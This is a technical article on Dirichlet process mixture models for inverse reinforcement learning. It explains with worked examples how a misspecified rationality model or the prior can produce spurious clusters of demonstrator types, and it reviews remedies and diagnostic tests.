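# Spurious demonstrator types created by wrong rationality models in Dirichlet process mixtures

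## Reward types, noisy choices and the Dirichlet process mixture

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of statistical methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. An analyst records the agent's choices, assumes they serve some reward function (a rule that scores every outcome), and estimates that function. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, mention using these methods to infer taxi drivers' preferred routes from their GPS records and to estimate patients' preferences about when to receive a liver transplant from a living donor.

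Records like these often come from many people, who may want different things, so a single reward function fitted to all of them may describe none of them. Analysts can instead estimate a separate reward function for each group of people with a Dirichlet process mixture, a Bayesian model that sorts data into clusters without fixing their number beforehand. Readers can easily take the output to show how many types of people the population contains and what each type wants.

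That reading depends on the accuracy of the behaviour model, the assumed rule that turns a person's wants into choices. Two people can want the same thing and still act differently, because one is more careless or less patient, or responds to something the analyst left out. If the behaviour model doesn't account for such differences, they can show up as extra clusters.

### From rewards to choices

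Researchers usually describe the situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A demonstrator, meaning a person or agent whose choices the analyst observes, moves from state to state by choosing actions. Each step earns a reward, which much of this literature takes to be a weighted sum of features:

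R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θ_Dφ_D(s, a)

The features φ are facts about a state and an action that the analyst chooses to record, such as whether a car has hit another car. The analyst hopes to learn the reward weights θ, which measure how much each feature matters to the demonstrator.

Later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the rate: a reward one step away is worth γ times its face value, and a reward two steps away γ² times. The action value Q then combines what an action earns at once with what it makes possible afterwards, supposing that the demonstrator goes on to act as well as possible:

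Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and E stands for the average over the states to which the action may lead.

A flawless demonstrator would always take the action with the highest Q. Real ones slip, so Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed only that better actions are more likely. Their formula is the Boltzmann choice rule:

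P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum running over all available actions a′

The inverse temperature β sets how consistently the demonstrator picks the better option. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. Ramachandran and Amir describe β as the analyst's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. In a footnote, they grant that the probabilities should strictly be conditional on β too, but they treat it as a plain parameter for simplicity. Much later work also treats β as a plain parameter.

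For example, suppose a walker at a junction can turn left to a café, one step away, or right towards a park, two steps away. The walk ends at either place. The walker's reward weights are 1 for reaching the café and 1.5 for reaching the park, and γ is 0.9. Turning left earns 1 immediately, so its Q is 1. Turning right earns nothing on the first step and 1.5 on the second, so its Q is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. With β = 2, the chance of choosing the park is 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.35)), or 0.67. With β = 5, it rises to 0.85. The rule contains β and Q only as a product, so doubling both reward weights and halving β would not change these chances.

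### The seating rule

Now suppose that many walkers pass the junction and the analyst wants to group them by reward. An ordinary mixture model has a fixed number K of components, each with its own reward weights and its own share of the population. Neal (2000), in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*, shows how the Dirichlet process version grows out of it. The analyst gives the K shares a symmetric Dirichlet prior (a standard distribution over proportions) with parameter κ/K, and lets K go to infinity. What remains is a simple rule for placing demonstrators one after another. When i − 1 demonstrators already have a cluster, the next one

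- joins existing cluster k with probability n_k / (i − 1 + κ), where n_k is the number of demonstrators already in it;
- opens a new cluster with probability κ / (i − 1 + κ).

Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant process because it resembles customers choosing between tables and preferring the crowded ones. A larger concentration parameter κ makes new clusters more likely. Before any data come in, two demonstrators share a cluster with probability 1 / (1 + κ), which is one half for κ = 1 and one sixth for κ = 5. The probability of a grouping does not depend on the order in which demonstrators arrive, so an algorithm can always treat the demonstrator it is currently assigning as the last to arrive.

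The seating rule is only the prior over clusters. To place a demonstrator, the analyst multiplies each seating weight by a likelihood, the probability of that demonstrator's choices. For an existing cluster, the product is n_k times the probability of the choices under that cluster's reward. For a new cluster, it is κ times the probability of the choices averaged over the prior on rewards.

In the junction example, suppose nine walkers already have clusters and κ is 1. Six are in cluster A, with the reward weights used above, so each picks the park 67 percent of the time at β = 2. Three are in cluster B, with weights of 1 for the café and 0.64 for the park, so each picks the park 30 percent of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the prior over rewards makes every probability of choosing the park, from 0 to 1, equally likely. A tenth walker then arrives and makes ten choices.

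Suppose the walker goes to the park three times and to the café seven times. Cluster A is twice the size of cluster B, but the choices fit B far better. The walker belongs to B with probability 81 percent, to A with probability 10 percent and to a new cluster with probability 9 percent.

Suppose instead that the walker goes to the café all ten times. The probability of this record is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, under cluster B, and averages 1/11, or about 0.091, over all possible rewards. Even after B is weighted by its three members, the probability of a new cluster is 52 percent. With twenty café visits out of twenty, it would be 95 percent. Each further choice multiplies the likelihood by another factor while the seating weights stay the same, so a long record can outweigh the prior.

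The tenth walker may want the same things as the members of cluster B. Someone with exactly B's reward weights and a β of 7 would go to the café all ten times with probability 0.61. A separate cluster for that person would be a spurious type, meaning one that would disappear if the analyst corrected the behaviour model without changing the true rewards.

### Choi and Kim's model

Before 2012, analysts with pooled data had two main Bayesian or likelihood-based options. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, estimated a separate reward for each task under a common prior, without grouping the tasks. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues grouped the data, but the analyst had to specify the number of groups. Choi and Kim combined Ramachandran and Amir's choice rule with the Dirichlet process mixture to infer the number of groups from the data.

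Their data are M trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions. The model describes how such data could arise, in three steps:

1. Each trajectory receives a cluster by the seating rule.
2. Each cluster receives its own vector of reward weights, drawn from a prior. In the main presentation this is a normal distribution for each weight, with a mean and variance that the analyst sets.
3. The actions in each trajectory follow the Boltzmann rule, with the cluster's reward weights and an inverse temperature common to all. (Choi and Kim write η for the inverse temperature and α for the concentration parameter.)

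Inference runs these steps backwards with a Metropolis-Hastings sampler, an algorithm that moves among possible answers and visits the more probable ones more often. In the first part of each pass, the sampler takes the trajectories one by one and proposes a cluster for each, using the seating rule alone. If the proposed cluster is new, the sampler draws its reward weights from the prior. It accepts the proposal with probability min{1, L_new / L_old}, where L_new and L_old are the likelihoods of the trajectory under the proposed and current rewards. In the second part, the sampler moves each cluster's reward weights a small step in the direction that increases the posterior, adds random noise, and accepts or rejects the result by a similar test. After many passes, the visited states give a posterior distribution over the groupings, the reward weights and the number of clusters.

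The analyst fixes the states, the transition probabilities, the features, the discount factor, the inverse temperature and κ. The sampler infers the reward weights θ and the cluster of each trajectory, and therefore the number of clusters. Clusters can therefore differ only in their reward weights. If one demonstrator is more careless than another, the model has no parameter for that difference and can only approximate it with a difference in θ.

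Choi and Kim could have estimated the inverse temperature in their mixture paper instead of fixing it. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf had already put a prior on it as well as on the reward. Three years after the mixture paper, in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Choi and Kim wrote that the accuracy of learning is sensitive to the fixed value, and they estimated it from the data. But that model has a single reward function and no clusters.

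### What the first experiments could check

Choi and Kim began with an 8 × 8 gridworld in which an agent moves in four directions and its moves go wrong with probability 0.2. The grid is divided into sixteen 2 × 2 blocks, each with its own feature. For every problem instance they drew three random reward functions and produced 2 to 12 trajectories of 40 steps from each. The groupings were poor with little data but improved with more, and the mixture did significantly better than Babeş-Vroman's method at both grouping the trajectories and recovering good policies, even when that method had the correct maximum of three clusters. Choi and Kim plot the cluster counts for the gridworld but do not give the numbers.

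In the second test, a simulated car drives on a three-lane road among slower cars, and six features record collisions, the current lane and the current speed. Choi and Kim built three drivers. Two prefer high speed without collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third prefers the lower speed and hitting other cars. Each driver supplied three 40-step trajectories, nine in all, and the researchers repeated the experiment on ten data sets.

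| Method | Clusters found (truth: 3) | F-score for the grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, normal prior on rewards | 3.10 ± 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Mixture, uniform prior on rewards | 3.30 ± 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Babeş-Vroman's method, at most 3 clusters | 2.20 ± 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Babeş-Vroman's method, at most 6 clusters | 3.10 ± 0.18 | 0.96 |

Figures after ± are standard errors, and an F-score of 1 would be a perfect grouping. The mixture's averages and errors match what we would see if one run in ten (normal prior) or three in ten (uniform prior) ended with four clusters and the rest with three. This is a good result, though an occasional surplus cluster appeared even under conditions that favoured the model.

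The experiments favoured the mixture. The drivers' tastes were defined on the same six features that the model used to explain them. Choi and Kim's formulation has a single set of transition probabilities and a single discount factor γ, and they describe no test in which the demonstrators discounted differently from the model. They also did not make any driver more error-prone than the others. The experiments therefore show that the mixture can separate demonstrators who differ only in their rewards, but they did not test what happens to the cluster count when demonstrators share a reward and differ in something else.

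The simulated drivers probably departed from the behaviour model in one respect. Choi and Kim assume that the data come from optimal policies, which never choose a suboptimal action, whereas the Boltzmann rule at any finite η sometimes does. The size of this gap is unknown because the paper does not give the values of η or γ. But the gap was the same for every driver, so it is less likely to make the sampler separate them than a gap that varied between drivers.

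### Newer versions

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, July 2026) presents a new implementation of essentially the same model. The study is small but useful because it reports its settings (β = 5, γ = 0.95 and κ = 5), which were all chosen beforehand. The demonstrators moved on a 10 × 10 grid of coloured objects. Half sought red and avoided blue, the other half did the reverse, and each half contributed ten trajectories of 20 steps. The seating rule alone would produce about 8.5 clusters on average for 20 trajectories with κ = 5. After 500 passes, the sampler had settled on two clusters and assigned every trajectory correctly.

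After only 300 passes, the sampler still had three clusters for κ between 1 and 5, and four for κ of 7 or 10. When Katupilla and Lakshminath split the work across 16 processors, they got 16 to 18 clusters, because their program did not merge copies of the same cluster that different processors returned with slightly different weights. Surplus clusters can thus come from stopping the sampler too early or from a bug, and anyone who suspects the behaviour model has to rule out both first. Their test with a third type of demonstrator is harder to use, because they report the correct count of three in all runs but also say that the sampler repeatedly merged two of the three groups.

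Other researchers have kept the open-ended cluster count but changed other parts of the method. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, replaced the full Bayesian sampler with a variant of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the groups and refitting the rewards. They also remark that clusters may be a sign that the model lacks a reward feature, and that adding it would explain all the demonstrations better. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represented rewards with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features.

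*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) makes a more radical change. It groups trajectories by similar behaviour, without a preset number of groups, and only then fits a reward to each group. This keeps a wrong choice rule from affecting the grouping, but people who act differently through carelessness could still form a cluster and receive their own reward function.

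### Trajectories or people

These methods also differ in what they cluster. In *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) observed workers on an onion-sorting line who sometimes picked up an onion to inspect it and sometimes just rolled the onions over for a quicker look. Because a worker could switch between the two techniques, the method clustered trajectories, and one person's trajectories could fall into two clusters. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) uses a smaller unit, clustering skills within a longer demonstration, each with its own subgoal.

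The difference matters for claims about types of people because Choi and Kim sort trajectories without telling the model which ones came from the same person. In their third experiment, four players of the video game *Mario Bros* supplied three trajectories each, and the mixture returned five clusters. One player liked killing enemies and avoided coins. Two of that player's trajectories went into one cluster and the third into another, although the rewards inferred for both clusters favoured killing enemies and penalised coins. Choi and Kim count only one of the twelve assignments as a mistake, a coin collector's trajectory that was put in an all-round expert's cluster. But treating each cluster as a person would give five players instead of four. An analyst who knows who produced each trajectory can prevent such splits by multiplying together the likelihoods of all of a person's choices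 and assigning the person to a single cluster.

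## What makes an inferred type spurious

An inferred type is spurious if it appears under the analyst's behaviour model but would disappear if the analyst applied the correct model to the same recorded choices. The correct model uses each demonstrator's actual β and γ and includes every feature they respond to. The true rewards, the prior and κ stay the same in both analyses. Researchers can run the corrected analysis on simulated demonstrators but not on real people, whose β and γ are unknown.

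### Four hard cases

In the earlier junction example, the café is one step away and the park two. Suppose all the walkers have the original reward weights (1 for the café and 1.5 for the park) and a β of 2, but half have a discount factor of 0.9 and half are less patient, at 0.6. The patient half choose the park 67 percent of the time and the impatient half 45 percent. An analyst who assumes γ₀ = 0.9 for everyone, and keeps the café's weight at 1, can only reproduce the 45 percent by giving the park a weight of 1.0. The analyst would conclude that half the walkers like the two places equally, but none of them do. This second reward type is spurious because it would disappear if the analyst gave the impatient walkers their own γ.

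The analysis would be wrong about how the two groups differ even if patience counts as a value. On that view, which is reasonable, the groups do differ in what they value, but the analysis describes people who dislike waiting as people who care less for parks.

In the next case, one walker with the same weights and γ = 0.9 chooses carefully when rested (β = 5) and carelessly when tired (β = 1). The walker picks the park 85 percent of the time when rested and 59 percent when tired. A model that fixes β₀ at 2 and sorts trajectories separately could explain the two kinds of day with park weights of 2.08 and 1.31, and so split one person into two types. The two types would merge if β could vary from day to day. But if tiredness makes the walker want to sit down sooner, the reward itself has changed, and two clusters would be correct. The choices at this junction can't show which explanation is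 true, so the analyst would need other evidence, such as choices where carelessness and a wish to sit down lead to different actions.

A small group can be genuine. Suppose 197 walkers have the weights above and three prefer the café, with weights of 1 and 0.64. Correcting the behaviour model would leave these three in their own type, so that type isn't spurious. It is hard to detect, though, because with κ = 1 the seating rule makes a split into 197 and 3 about 3.9 million times less probable than a single cluster of 200, and the three walkers' choices have to outweigh that. If the large group's reward is known, the prior on choice probabilities is uniform, and each of the three picks the park 30 percent of the time, 20 choices each make the odds of the split roughly even. With 30 choices each, the odds in favour of the split exceed 3,000 to 1.

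Finally, two reward vectors can imply the same behaviour. Only the difference between the two Q values matters at the junction, so weights of 1.9 for the café and 2.5 for the park produce the same choices as 1 and 1.5. If a sampler returned one cluster with each set of weights, the analyst would count one pattern of behaviour twice. The extra cluster would be a duplicate, not a spurious type, because it wouldn't come from an error in the behaviour model. Two groups could also truly hold these different rewards. Data from this junction could never separate them, but data from a different choice might. If the alternative to the café were going straight home for a reward of 0, walkers with a café weight of 1 would choose the café 88 percent of the time, and those with a weight of 1.9 would choose it 98 percent of the time.

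### Duplicates and unfinished sampling

An analyst can easily miss duplicate clusters by comparing their reward weights, since equivalent weight vectors can lie far apart. Comparing the choice probabilities that each cluster implies is safer, preferably in the situations where the analyst plans to use the results.

Spurious types also occur when no two parameter values are equivalent. *CliPS* (2026), a paper on identifying clusters in Bayesian mixtures, explains that when a finite mixture has more components than the data need, the surplus components either stay empty or take the same parameters as a component already in use, depending on the prior over the weights. The analyst then has to merge the duplicates. *Repulsive mixtures via the sparsity-inducing partition prior* (2025) discusses a related problem, in which a prior that doesn't discourage cluster centres from lying close together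 can produce several overlapping, redundant clusters.

Poor sampling is a separate problem, and it accounted for the surplus clusters in Katupilla and Lakshminath's shorter runs. An easy check is to run several samplers from different starting points, some with one large cluster and some with many small ones. If they end with different numbers of clusters, the analyst shouldn't interpret any of the results yet. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the samplers may all have got stuck in the same way, and it doesn't show whether the behaviour model is right.

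### Why the Dirichlet process keeps adding small clusters

Even a perfect sampler and a correct behaviour model don't guarantee the right number of clusters. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) proves this for n independent draws from one normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions, each with variance 1, with a standard normal prior on their means and κ = 1. The true distribution is therefore one of the components available to the model, and the correct number of clusters is one. But the posterior probability of one cluster falls to 0 as n grows.

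This happens because there are many ways to split off a very small cluster. Under the seating rule with κ = 1, the grouping that puts all n observations together has prior probability 1/n. A grouping that sets one particular observation apart has probability 1/(n(n − 1)), which is n − 1 times smaller. But any of the n observations could be the one set apart, and together these n groupings have slightly more prior probability than the single cluster.

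The likelihood does little to rule them out. A cluster of one can place its mean near its only member, which nearly makes up for having to average over the prior on means. Miller and Harrison show that when the data average close to 0, setting one observation apart reduces the likelihood by a factor of no more than about √2. The odds of two clusters against one therefore stay above 0.71, and the probability of one cluster can't settle above 59 percent. (Their published bound works out at 74 percent, because they needed only some ceiling below 1 and counted half of these groupings.)

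Pairs, triples and larger groups can also split off. All the ways of setting apart k observations have a combined prior weight of about 1/k relative to the single cluster, and on standard normal data the average likelihood penalty for splitting them off disappears as n grows. The odds against a single cluster therefore eventually exceed any partial sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and these sums grow without bound. They grow slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of terms, so the proof is no reason to expect the probability of one cluster to fall quickly.

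The same arithmetic works for people choosing between a café and a park. Suppose every walker has the original reward weights and makes ten choices, and one walker goes to the park seven times. With the uniform prior on choice probabilities, this record is about 0.35 times as likely under a cluster of one as under the true reward. Among 100 walkers, the seating rule gives odds of 99 to 1 for joining the existing cluster, so the odds that this walker sits alone are only about 1 to 280. But if all 100 have similar records, the odds that one of them sits alone, rather than none, are again about 0.35. With 10,000 walkers they are still 0.35, because the number of walkers who could sit alone grows as fast as the seating rule's odds against each one doing so.

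Miller and Harrison (2014), in *Inconsistency of Pitman–Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components*, extended the result to many other component distributions. Their theorem covers discrete data if at least one possible observation has positive probability under every parameter value. Boltzmann choices meet this condition because the exponential in the rule is never zero, so every available action has positive probability under every reward. So in a mixture like Choi and Kim's, with fixed κ and trajectories of equal length, the posterior probability of the true number of types can't converge to 1 as trajectories accumulate, even if the analyst has β, γ and the features exactly right.

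Miller and Harrison were concerned about practice as well as theory, because population geneticists had been using a Dirichlet process program called Structurama to count distinct populations of animals and plants. One of the program's demonstrations used genetic data from 216 impalas of two subspecies. Officials may rely on such counts in conservation decisions. Miller and Harrison objected to reading the number of clusters as the number of populations, but not to Dirichlet process mixtures as such, which estimate the overall distribution of the data very well.

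Yang, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *On Posterior Inference for the Number of Clusters*, derived lower bounds on the probability of s + 1 clusters relative to s. For normal components with a uniform prior on their means, the bound is proportional to κ and inversely proportional to both s and the width of the prior. They also note that, in general, no finite upper bound exists.

*Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) shows that when n observations come from K smooth distributions of the kind the model assumes, the number of clusters grows in proportion to log n, but the share of observations outside the K largest clusters shrinks towards zero. The total weight of the surplus components falls at a rate close to 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 observations and 0.01 for 10,000, though the theorem doesn't give the constant that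 multiplies this rate. The proof covers only continuous measurements whose distributions differ only in location, so it is a plausible guess that the result also holds for choice data.

### Ways to recover the right count

One remedy is to put a prior on κ. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can be enough, although Miller and Harrison had suspected it might not be. When κ is fixed, each additional cluster multiplies the prior weight by κ, whatever the sample size. When κ has a prior, that factor becomes an average over the values of κ that are plausible given the current clusters. This average shrinks roughly as 1/log n, so the model gradually penalizes small extra clusters more as the number of demonstrators n grows. The change is slow, since going from 100 demonstrators to 10,000 only halves the factor.

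Ascolani and colleagues proved their main result for distributions that have the same shape, are zero outside a bounded interval and don't overlap. For these, a fixed κ gives the wrong number of clusters and a suitable prior on κ gives the right one. A uniform prior between 0 and any upper limit is suitable. A gamma prior may have to concentrate near zero. In one of their examples, the proof needs a rate of at least 38, so a gamma with shape 1 would have a mean κ of at most about 0.026. Choice data don't fit these assumptions, because two groups of walkers with different rewards will still produce some identical records. The authors also expect that even slight misfit in the components would make the number of clusters grow without limit.

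Another approach leaves the model alone and cleans up its output. Guha, Ho and Nguyen (2019), in *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling*, call their procedure merge-truncate-merge. It takes one draw from the posterior, meaning a list of components with their parameters and weights, and works as follows:

1. Go through the components in random order, and merge any component that lies within a distance ω of an earlier one.
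2. Set aside the components whose weight is below a threshold that depends on ω and a tuning constant c. Also set aside any component so close to a heavier one that moving its weight there would change the mixture very little.
3. Give the weight of everything set aside to the nearest remaining component.

For example, suppose the café's weight is fixed at 1 and a draw contains park weights of 1.50, 1.46, 0.64 and 3.0, with shares of 60, 12, 25 and 3 percent. With ω = 0.1 and a threshold of 10 percent, the procedure merges 1.50 with 1.46, removes the 3 percent component and adds its share to the merged one. Two types remain, with shares of 75 and 25 percent.

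Guha and colleagues proved that the resulting count converges to the true number of components if the model is correct and ω shrinks slightly more slowly than the posterior's error. But with a finite sample, the procedure might remove a real group that makes up 3 percent of the population. It also measures distance between parameters, so it could keep the equivalent rewards (1, 1.5) and (1.9, 2.5) as separate types. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the posterior converges to a single true set of parameters, which can't happen when different rewards imply identical choices.

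The analyst can also replace the Dirichlet process with a finite mixture that has a prior on the number of components. This model draws the number of components, then draws their weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so it favors tiny clusters less. If 100 demonstrators fall into exactly two clusters, the chance that one cluster has a single member is 20 percent under the Dirichlet process prior and 2 percent under a two-component mixture with a uniform prior on the weights. Guha and colleagues proved that the posterior for such a model concentrates on the true number of components under fairly mild conditions, again provided the component model is correct.

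Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, tested how much the prior matters in practice. They simulated two-dimensional data from three well-separated normal groups and fitted a mixture with ten components. This is a finite approximation to the Dirichlet process, in which κ equals ten times the Dirichlet parameter of each component. The average number of clusters in the posterior was:

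| Observations | Parameter 0.01 (κ = 0.1) | Parameter 1 (κ = 10) | Parameter 2.5 (κ = 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 200 | 3.04 | 6.9 | 9.5 |
| 2,000 | 3.07 | 8.1 | 9.98 |
| 20,000 | 3.01 | 8.7 | about 10 |

With κ = 0.1 the count was close to three even for 20,000 observations, although the model is provably inconsistent for any fixed κ. With κ = 25 nearly all ten components were in use by 200 observations. The choice of κ mattered far more here than the inconsistency, which is a good reason for anyone reporting a number of types to repeat the analysis with several values of κ.

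Alamichel and colleagues also applied merge-truncate-merge to these results. The number of clusters left depended on c, with small values leaving surplus clusters and large values removing too many. They suggest trying a range of values and looking for an interval over which the number of clusters stays constant, which they always found with 2,000 or more observations.

### Surplus from the prior and surplus from misfit

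*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) compared the effects of the prior and of a wrong component model. The researchers generated 50 data sets of 10,000 points from four normal groups, which made up 44, 30, 25 and 1 percent of the data. With the correct component model, the Dirichlet process mixture often had more than four clusters, and the extra ones were small. The researchers then condensed the posterior samples into one representative grouping by minimising the variation of information, a measure of how much two groupings differ. This gave four clusters in all 50 data sets. The small extra clusters dropped out because their members changed from one posterior sample to the next, while the real 1 percent group remained.

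Some common methods of condensing the samples create extra clusters. One returned 161 clusters on a data set with four groups.

The researchers next fitted a model that doesn't allow the two measurements to be correlated within a group, although they were correlated in the group with 30 percent of the data. The same summary now usually gave seven clusters. In one example, four components together covered the correlated group. Using a prior on the number of components didn't solve the problem, as that model also usually gave seven. When Chaumeny and colleagues analysed gene activity in 3,005 mouse cells of seven known types, the most probable count was eight under either prior if the model allowed correlations. Without correlations, it was 16 with a prior on the number of components and 18 with the Dirichlet process.

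The extra components in the simulation overlapped because they were approximating a single continuous shape. Differences between people can produce more distinct clusters. In the example of the patient and impatient walkers, the spurious type contains half the population. With 200 choices from each walker, the expected park rates of 67 and 45 percent are about six standard errors apart, so nearly everyone would fall clearly into one cluster or the other. Dropping every cluster with less than 2 percent of the walkers would keep this spurious type but remove the genuine type, the three people in 200 who prefer the café.

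## How misfit turns into extra clusters

The impatient walkers formed a spurious type because the model had no parameter for their impatience. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its free parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data. Misspecification doesn't always lead to extra clusters, because a second cluster has to improve the fit by enough to outweigh the penalty for its additional parameters.

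### What a second cluster gains and costs

Suppose an analyst fits the best single type to a large population, then the best mixture of two types. Let g be the increase in average log-likelihood per demonstrator, measured in nats (a gain of one nat multiplies the likelihood by e, or about 2.7). This is also the amount by which the second type reduces the KL divergence, which is the average log-likelihood lost by using the model's distribution in place of the true one. With M demonstrators, the total gain in log-likelihood is about M × g.

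The cost comes from averaging over the prior. A Bayesian comparison doesn't use the second cluster's best fit. It uses the likelihood averaged over all the values that the cluster's parameters might take. As M grows, the range of values that fit well narrows in proportion to 1/√M, so each free parameter costs a factor of about √M, or ½ log M nats. A second type adds D reward weights and one population share:

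cost ≈ ((D + 1) / 2) × log M

Ascolani proves a lower bound of this form for Dirichlet process mixtures whose component model is correct. The bound is a power of the sample size, and each additional true type adds (D + 1)/2 to the exponent. The concentration parameter adds κ/2 for both one type and two, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the number of demonstrators at which a second cluster begins to pay:

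| Gain per demonstrator (nats) | M with one reward weight | M with six reward weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 180 |
| 0.01 | 650 | 2,800 |
| 0.001 | 9,100 | 37,000 |

These figures are rough because they leave out a constant that depends on κ, the prior over rewards and how much the two types overlap. But linear growth eventually exceeds logarithmic growth whatever the constant, so any gain above zero will justify a second cluster if the population is large enough.

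In the earlier example, half the walkers choose the park 67 percent of the time and the other half 45 percent. The café's weight stays at 1, so the model has one free reward weight. If each walker makes two choices, adding a second type improves the fit by only 0.0012 nats per walker, and it takes about 7,700 walkers for the total gain to outweigh the added complexity. With five choices each, the gain is 0.011 nats per walker and about 600 walkers are enough. With ten, the gain is 0.043 nats and about 110 walkers are enough. For short records like these, halving the gap between the two groups would reduce the gain per walker about sixteenfold.

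When people differ in something the model leaves out, collecting more data per person makes spurious types more likely. With 200 choices each, the gain is about 4.2 nats per walker, and two walkers are enough to produce separate clusters. If one goes to the park 134 times and the other 90 times, the odds that they belong to separate clusters are about 2,400 to 1, given κ = 1 and a uniform prior on choice probabilities.

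### When a second cluster helps at all

The gain can also be zero. To see when, let p*(x) be the probability of a record x under the best single type, and let p_θ(x) be its probability under some other reward θ. Now move a small share ε of the population from the best single type to θ. The average log-likelihood changes by about ε × (E[p_θ(x) / p*(x)] − 1), where E is the average over the true distribution of records. A second type therefore helps if, for some θ,

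E[ p_θ(x) / p*(x) ] > 1

The condition is also necessary. The average log-likelihood is a concave function of the population shares, so if any mixture fits better than the best single type, the fit must start improving with the first small step from that type towards the mixture. If no θ has a ratio above 1, adding any number of types won't improve the fit.

This condition is often called Lindsay's gradient condition, and it is part of the geometric theory of maximum likelihood for mixtures that Lindsay (1983) set out in *The Geometry of Mixture Likelihoods*. Polyanskiy and Wu (2020), in *Self-regularizing Property of Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Mixture Models*, derive the finite-sample version, which averages over the observed records. They also show that at the best mixture no θ has a ratio above 1, and every type in the mixture has a ratio of exactly 1. Kleijn and van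 der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that the population version holds even when the model is wrong.

At the junction the ratio has a simple form. Let p̄ be the overall share of park visits, 56 percent. If a walker's own park rate differs from p̄ by δ, and the candidate type's rate differs from p̄ by d, then the ratio for T choices is the average over walkers of

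(1 + δd / (p̄(1 − p̄)))ᵀ

For a candidate with the patient walkers' rate of 67 percent, this is 1.11 when T is 10 and 1.002 when T is 2. When T is 1, it is exactly 1 for every candidate, because the walkers' deviations from the overall share average to zero.

A model can fit very badly without a second cluster improving the fit. Suppose every walker strictly alternates between the park and the café for ten days. The best single type chooses the park half the time and gives each walker's record a probability of 1 in 1,024, a loss of 6.9 nats per walker. A candidate type that chooses the park with probability θ has a likelihood ratio of (4θ(1 − θ))⁵ relative to that type, which is never above 1. The model can't represent alternation, however many types it has. An analyst therefore can't predict the number of extra clusters from the size of the misfit alone.

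### The local condition and Chesher's result

For rewards close to the best single type, the condition takes a form that an analyst can check. The score of a record is the slope of its log-likelihood with respect to the reward weights, evaluated at the best single type. The model's information is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the same point. If the model is correct, the variance of the score equals the information. With one reward weight, moving it by a small amount h gives

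E[ p_θ(x) / p*(x) ] ≈ 1 + ½h² × (variance of the score − information)

A nearby second type therefore improves the fit when the score varies more than the information implies. With several weights, this only has to hold in one direction. For one-step choices, the score is β times the difference between the features a demonstrator obtained and those the model expected. The condition is then met when feature totals vary more between demonstrators than the model predicts.

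In the junction example with ten choices per demonstrator, the model predicts a variance of 2.46 for the number of park visits. The actual variance is 3.53, about 43 percent higher, because the population contains two groups. In the strict alternation example, the model predicts a variance of 2.5, but the actual variance is 0.

The local condition can miss types far away. Suppose 98 percent of the walkers alternate, 1 percent always go to the park and 1 percent always go to the café. The variance of the park count is 0.5, well below the predicted 2.5. But a candidate that always chooses the park has a ratio of 0.01 × 1,024, or about 10, so adding it would greatly improve the fit. An analyst should therefore evaluate the ratio over the whole range of plausible rewards.

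Econometricians were already comparing score variance with information in the information matrix test, which White introduced as a general check for misspecification. Chesher (1984), in *Testing for Neglected Heterogeneity*, wanted to detect cases where individuals have different parameters but the analyst has assumed they are all the same. Chesher's test of the hypothesis that the parameters have zero variance turned out to be White's test.

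Chesher recommended the test as a diagnostic for models of individual economic behaviour. But the result is a problem for anyone counting types, because the evidence that would lead an analyst to add a second reward type is, at least locally, the same as the evidence that the behaviour model is wrong.

Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana, in *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models*, derived the test for a close relative of the Boltzmann rule. They simulated samples of 125, 500 and 2,000 observations under three departures from the model. In the first, the population had two equal subgroups with different coefficients. In the second, the coefficients followed a normal distribution. In the third, everyone had the same coefficients but the choice rule was a nested logit, in which some options share unobserved influences. They report that the test has good power against these alternatives,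 so an analyst can't tell from a rejection alone whether people want different things or the choice rule is wrong for everybody.

They recommend that researchers report the test routinely. That seems sensible here too, since the test takes far less work than fitting a mixture. The usual critical values reject correct models too often in small samples, but simulating 99 data sets from the fitted model and using those as the reference largely fixed this.

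### Shared misfit and varying misfit

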